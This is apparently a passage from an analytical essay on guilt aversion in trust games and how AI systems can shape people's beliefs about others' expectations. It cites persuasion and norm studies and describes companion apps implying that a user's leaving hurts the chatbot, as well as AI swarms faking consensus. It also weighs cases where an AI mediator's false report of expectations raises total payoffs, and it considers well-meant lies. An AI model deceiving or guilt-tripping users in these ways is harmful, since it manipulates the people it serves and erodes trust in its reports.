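Software that works for a charity has the opposite incentive, to make people feel that they ought to give. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or, in a comparison group, a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. On average, people who chatted with a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who chatted with Claude gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

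This shows that a short conversation with an AI system can change what people do with small amounts of money. It is weaker evidence about the effect of expectations, because the researchers had told the system to explain what donations achieve, which would persuade an altruist to give whether or not anyone expected it. In their other experiments, on political opinions, the system's advantage over people seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than trained debaters. A statement about what someone expects, such as "She is counting on you", is a single claim, so the advantage may not carry over to statements of this kind.

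Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The proportion of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied. Those claims were about public facts that anyone could look up, and a claim about what a friend privately expects is harder to check.

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, looked more directly at beliefs about other people. Participants discussed giving to a children's charity with five AI agents that argued for donating. The agents either resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation or had random identities. Participants with similar agents raised their average donation from $0.23 to $1.04, and the others from $0.16 to $0.38. Those with similar agents also reported stronger norms and more pressure to give. One said, "I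 felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

The study is a pilot with 29 participants, and no group discussed donations without the agents. The agents both made arguments and set an example, so we can't separate the two effects. Still, simple guilt aversion doesn't easily explain the result. The researchers wanted to know whether people respond to a group they know isn't real, and such a group has no expectations to disappoint. Participants may have treated the agents as evidence of what people normally do.

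AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, sometimes make claims about their own feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a test in which a language model posed as a user on several companion apps, exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Some of the apps' replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. If nothing in the software can feel let down, the user's utility, calculated from the real expectation rather than the claimed one, is the same whether he stays or leaves. But a guilt-prone user who believes the claim may stay longer than he wanted to.

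The same thing can happen with whole groups. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that large numbers of coordinated AI accounts could sway people by faking a consensus, because people follow their peers more readily than the evidence. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), an experiment on groups of people and AI agents, the proportion of agents affected which consensus formed and how strong it was. The effect didn't grow steadily with the number of agents, so results from one-on-one conversations with a chatbot may not predict what happens in a group.

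Chatbots can also affect what people think is right, and this effect may last longer than that of any single claim about expectations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people who discussed a moral scenario with a chatbot changed their judgments, and the change remained two weeks later. But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their political opinions again after five to ten months, the AI system's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

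### A forecast that makes itself true

An AI system could also talk to both players before the game. Suppose they are in the equilibrium without trust, where each gets 5, and the system tells both of them that sharing is expected. If the truster believes this and the trustee knows that she does, she trusts him and he shares. Each then gets 10, and the system's statement, which was false when it was made, is now true.

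Both players have to hear the mediator's message. If the mediator tells only the trustee, the truster keeps her money. If it tells only her, she trusts him, but he can conclude only that she expected at least 5. If he thinks she expected 5, grabbing is worth 11 to him, so he may well grab. Each player also has to know that the other has heard. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same distinction for messages about social norms. A private message changes what the recipient thinks, while a public one also changes what she thinks the others think.

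If the mediator says "She expects you to share," it is falsely reporting what she thinks at that moment. It could truthfully say "If you both expect sharing, sharing is the best choice for each of you, and I am telling you both this." This can have the same effect, and it also lets them see that the outcome depends on their believing it.

An honest announcement works only if enough trustees are prone to guilt. Suppose 80 per cent of trustees have a θ of 0.6 and the rest care only about money. The mediator can truthfully announce that 80 per cent will share. Trusters then expect 8, so grabbing is worth 9.2 to the guilt-prone trustees, which is less than sharing, and they share. If only 60 per cent are guilt-prone, announcing that 60 per cent will share makes the announcement false. Trusters then expect 6, so grabbing is worth 10.4 to the guilt-prone trustees, which is more than sharing, and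 nobody shares.

In that second population, a lie would work better than the truth, at least for a while. If the mediator announced that everybody would share and the players believed it, the guilt-prone 60 per cent would share. Trusters would get 6 on average instead of the 5 they get by keeping, and every trustee would get at least 10. But four trusters in ten would lose their 5 because they believed the announcement. Once trusters noticed, their expectations would fall to 6, the guilt-prone trustees would start grabbing, and the mediator could not restore trust by telling the truth.

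Sometimes a mediator can raise expectations just by reporting facts. A survey in 125 countries found that 69 per cent of people would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but that on average people thought only 43 per cent would. This mistake may lead people who would contribute if others did to hold back. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) cite these figures in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, but say the evidence that correcting the mistake changes behaviour is mixed.

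### What a learner that ignores beliefs concludes

An assistant acting for the trustee has to learn what he wants, usually from his past choices. Suppose he shared with a truster who expected 9 and grabbed from one who expected 5.5. A learning program that records only the moves and the money will record different choices from the same options.

If the program assumes that he values the truster's money at a fixed fraction a of his own, only an a of exactly 0.4 explains both choices, because he would then be indifferent between them. The program will probably treat one of the choices as a mistake. If most of the trusters it has seen were confident, he will mostly have shared, and the program might estimate a at 0.5 and treat him as an altruist who occasionally slips. If most had low hopes, it might estimate a at 0.3.

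Both conclusions lead to bad decisions. With an a of 0.5, the program always shares, which leaves him 0.7 worse off when the truster expected 5.5. It would also pay 1 on his behalf to give 3 to a stranger who knew nothing about it, although he feels no guilt towards people who expect nothing. With an a of 0.3, it always grabs, which leaves him 1.4 worse off and the truster 10 worse off when she expected 9. People are unlikely to excuse this because a machine did it. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered an equal split the most appropriate choice in a dictator game, whether a person or a language model made it.

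The program could also conclude that his preferences keep changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a framework for people whose preferences do change, and in which an AI system can cause the change. It compares eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The trustee's θ never changes, but his ranking of sharing and grabbing does, and the assistant can reverse it with one sentence. A program that treats the reversal as a new preference would count the understatement as giving him what he wanted.

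Recording what he thought the truster expected solves much of the problem. If he grabbed when he thought she expected 5.5 and shared when he thought she expected 9, his θ is between 0.44 and 0.73, and the program can predict his choice for most other expectations. His motive is still uncertain, because a man who took her expectation as a clue to normal behaviour would have made the same two choices. Research on partly informed raters has found a similar problem. Even when a learning method takes into account what the rater could see, the ratings can fit several different goals, and further learning can't show which is right without extra assumptions.

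### Rules for reporting what others expect

Four rules for assistants seem worth considering, and each has a cost.

An assistant could report an expectation only when it has evidence for one, such as something the other person wrote or did. In the mini-game, the truster's decision to trust is evidence that she probably expected at least 5. Without such evidence the assistant has to guess, and language models are unreliable at guessing what people think about one another. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to estimate how willing people in each country thought their compatriots were to pay for climate action. Given detailed data about the country, the best model was off by about 5 percentage points, no better than a simple statistical formula, and two others were off by 13 and 15. All of them did worse in poorer countries. These were small or older models, but estimating a national average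 is presumably easier than estimating what one particular person expects.

In the mini-game, an error of 13 percentage points in the probability of sharing shifts the expected payoff by 1.3 units of money. A real expectation of 7.5 could then be reported as 6.2, which would lead the trustee to grab instead of sharing.

Models also make systematic mistakes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models that simulated people's views of public opinion overestimated how many people were neutral. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), AI agents discussed a policy that 80 per cent of their group privately opposed. After watching most of the group go along with it, the dissenting agents estimated the opposition at 66, 49 or 42 per cent, depending on the model. An assistant that inferred a family's expectations from a polite group chat could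 make the same mistake.

The argument against requiring grounds is that silence can also influence the trustee. He will use his own guess, which may be worse than the assistant's, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval. An assistant without grounds could mention that the other person may be expecting something and suggest asking her. An assistant with evidence should say whether it is about what people do, what they personally approve of or what they think the group approves of, since "most people think you should" could mean either of the last two.

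If the AI system stated its uncertainty, that would help the trustee decide whether to find out more. Grabbing leaves the truster with nothing, so his guilt depends only on her average expectation, and "about 7.25" and "either 5.5 or 9" are equally useful for deciding whether to grab. But only the second answer lets him see that learning her actual expectation could change his decision. Learning it is worth 0.35 to him on average, so he should message her to ask if that costs him less.

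But a range lets him pick the number he likes. If he tells himself that she expects 5.5, he can grab and feel that he has 10.7, although grabbing was worth only 9.65 given what he knew. In the experiments described earlier, people who weren't told who would receive a machine's earnings reasoned in a similarly convenient way. An assistant could give its best single estimate along with the range.

A ban on inventing expectations is the easiest rule to defend, though some people would accept exceptions. If the assistant tells the trustee that the expectation is 9 when it is really 5.5, the two players' total rises from 14 to 20. Anyone who cares only about the total would allow the lie, provided that nobody found out. But the person who asked for help ends up 0.7 worse off, and if users learn that assistants do this, they will ignore accurate reports as well. The honest version of the mediator's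 announcement achieves the same benefit whenever enough trustees are guilt-prone.

Well-meant lies are harder to rule out. Suppose the trustee has already grabbed the money and can't give it back. If an AI system falsely tells him that the trustor expected only 5, his felt utility rises from 8.6 to 11, and nobody loses any money. But he could still apologise, and the experiments on flattery suggest that reassurance makes him less likely to. If she would value an apology, the lie can leave her worse off.

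The assistant could also ask the truster before passing on what she expects. If she tells it in confidence that she expects only 5.5 and it repeats this to the trustee, he grabs and she loses 10. This is a strong reason to ask, particularly if both of them use the same assistant.

But asking the truster's permission to share her expectation creates two problems. If the trustee knows that the assistant always asks, he can infer a low expectation from a refusal, because trusters who expect 9 will agree and those who expect 5.5 will refuse. And if the truster knows that he will see her answer, he can rely on it no more than on any other truster's claim to be confident. Researchers who showed people real guesses also had to choose between telling the guessers that their guesses would be shown and getting sincere answers. An assistant could avoid the first problem by not revealing whether it had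 asked, or by asking before the truster knows who the trustee will be, when a refusal would reveal little about what she expects from him.
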